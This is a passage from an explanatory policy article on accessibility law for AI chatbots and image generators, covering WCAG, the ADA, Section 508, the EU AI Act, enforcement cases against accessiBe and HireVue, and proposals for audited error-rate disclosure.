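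The bank cannot pass these problems to the vendor because, as Deacon stresses, the organisation that uses the chat window gets the complaints and faces the legal risk. WCAG lets website owners state that their site conforms except for third-party content they can't control, but Deacon warns that such a statement won't satisfy a regulator or someone who cannot reach support. He recommends testing the chatbot before buying it and after every vendor update. He considers a chat button that doesn't work from the keyboard the most severe fault, because keyboard users can't open the chat.

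### A standalone image generator

If a company with no premises sells subscriptions to an image generator, its duties under Title III in the United States depend on how a court treats online businesses. A state university that licenses the generator has to make sure it meets WCAG 2.1 level AA by April 2027 or April 2028, depending on the population the university serves. In the EU, the sign-up and payment pages probably have to be accessible, but the generator itself may not have to be.

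Section 508 and EN 301 549 also set requirements for authoring tools, which are software used to create content. Section 508 requires these tools to let users produce content that meets WCAG 2.0. An image generator sold to a federal agency should therefore let staff add a description to each picture. Adobe Firefly's automatic descriptions could help, but only if they are accurate and stay with the picture when someone downloads it.

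The AI Act requires companies to mark generated images so that software can detect them. According to OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, the company's images carry hidden data or watermarks, and anyone can check an image on its verification page. This could suit blind people better than a visible label, since a screen reader could in principle announce the mark. But they would learn only that AI made the image, not what it shows.

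Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. No comparable rule covers image generators that depict disabled people inaccurately.

### Complaints and enforcement

In the best-known US enforcement case, the Federal Trade Commission announced in January 2025 that accessiBe would pay $1 million. Using consumer protection law rather than disability law, the commission alleged that the company had falsely claimed its AI-powered plug-in could make any website comply with WCAG.

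In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which sells video interview software. According to the complaint, a deaf Intuit employee had to do an automated video interview for a promotion, and Intuit refused her request for human captioning. She did not get the job, and her feedback included advice to practise active listening. HireVue called the complaint baseless and said Intuit had not used its AI assessment.

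Neither case involved a general chatbot with unlabelled buttons or an image description that gave the wrong dose. Enabled.in counts nearly 2,800 federal lawsuits over digital accessibility in 2023 and calls chatbots an increasing target, but gives no figures for them. Under Title III, a private plaintiff who wins can get a court order and legal fees but not damages, so few people have much reason to sue over a single chatbot.

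### Better enforcement or new rules

One view is that existing law is enough if someone enforces it. Most faults that inspectors find in chatbots, such as unlabeled buttons and menus that don't work from the keyboard, already fail WCAG at level A or AA. Gorla (2026), in *Accessibility in the age of AI*, cites WebAIM's yearly survey of one million home pages, which found more accessibility errors and more pages failing WCAG in 2026, after several years of gradual improvement. Gorla thinks AI-written code has probably contributed, though the survey doesn't show the cause. If companies ignore the rules they already have, more rules may not help. New rules can also take many years. The Department of Justice took 14 years to get from its first proposal to the Title II rule, and then postponed it.

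General laws can also apply to some wrong answers from AI tools. Under the ADA's regulations, a public body may have to provide a blind person with a "qualified reader", a person who reads "effectively, accurately, and impartially". A lawyer could argue that a city which replaces that reader with an AI tool must meet the same standard. From 9 December 2026, EU countries also have to apply new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the specific needs of its intended users. A blind person injured because an app made for blind people misstated a dose might therefore have a claim.

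The ADA argument helps only if a public body or business owes the person the information, not if the person chooses an app themselves. Product liability applies only after someone has been injured and can trace the injury to the tool, and blind users often don't notice its errors.

Others argue that generated answers need their own rules. A chatbot that fully met WCAG could still give blind users false descriptions and give people with intellectual disabilities answers they cannot follow. The policy paper *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (March 2025) lists misleading answers and hallucinations among the risks specific to disabled people.

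The American Foundation for the Blind has recommendations for developers, companies that use AI, and governments. The table compares some of these recommendations with existing rules.

| Recommendation | Existing rules |
|---|---|
| Follow the latest version of WCAG, including at the launch of updates | Partly covered, but the laws use older versions and may not cover general chatbots |
| Let users adjust response time in voice conversations, including for stuttering | WCAG has a criterion on time limits, but not one written for pauses in speech |
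| Give users ways to confirm answers, especially image descriptions | Not covered |
| Tell users when the AI is uncertain | Not covered |
| Disclose AI in hiring, health insurance and educational testing | Partly covered by the EU's AI Act |
| Let users switch easily to a human agent for sensitive matters | In Canada's voluntary standard |

The foundation calls for "enforceable guardrails" in areas such as automated job tests and decisions on health benefits. For everyday image descriptions, it wants developers to give users ways to check accuracy, and doesn't ask governments to regulate it. It also says that companies should make their own documents accessible when they can, instead of expecting disabled people to do it with AI tools.

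A law that required correct answers would probably do harm. No company could always comply, and the safest response would be to refuse more questions, which would deprive blind users of many useful answers. A more sensible law would regulate what companies measure and offer, which inspectors could check. For example, it could require the maker of a visual description tool to publish the tool's error rate on blurred and badly framed photos taken by blind people, and require general chatbots to show a "simpler version" option without the user having to ask.

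Such rules would have weaknesses too. Companies might train their models on the test photos or publish only flattering results, so someone independent would have to choose the photos and replace them regularly. Small developers might struggle with the cost. Disabled people would also need a say in what the tests measure. *Disability Inclusive AI*, a joint project of the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls for putting disabled people at the centre of AI auditing and policy.

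Universities and government agencies could ask more of AI suppliers without a new law. Many already ask for an accessibility conformance report before they buy software. They could also ask how often an AI tool misreads a medicine label and whether people with intellectual disabilities have tested its answers.
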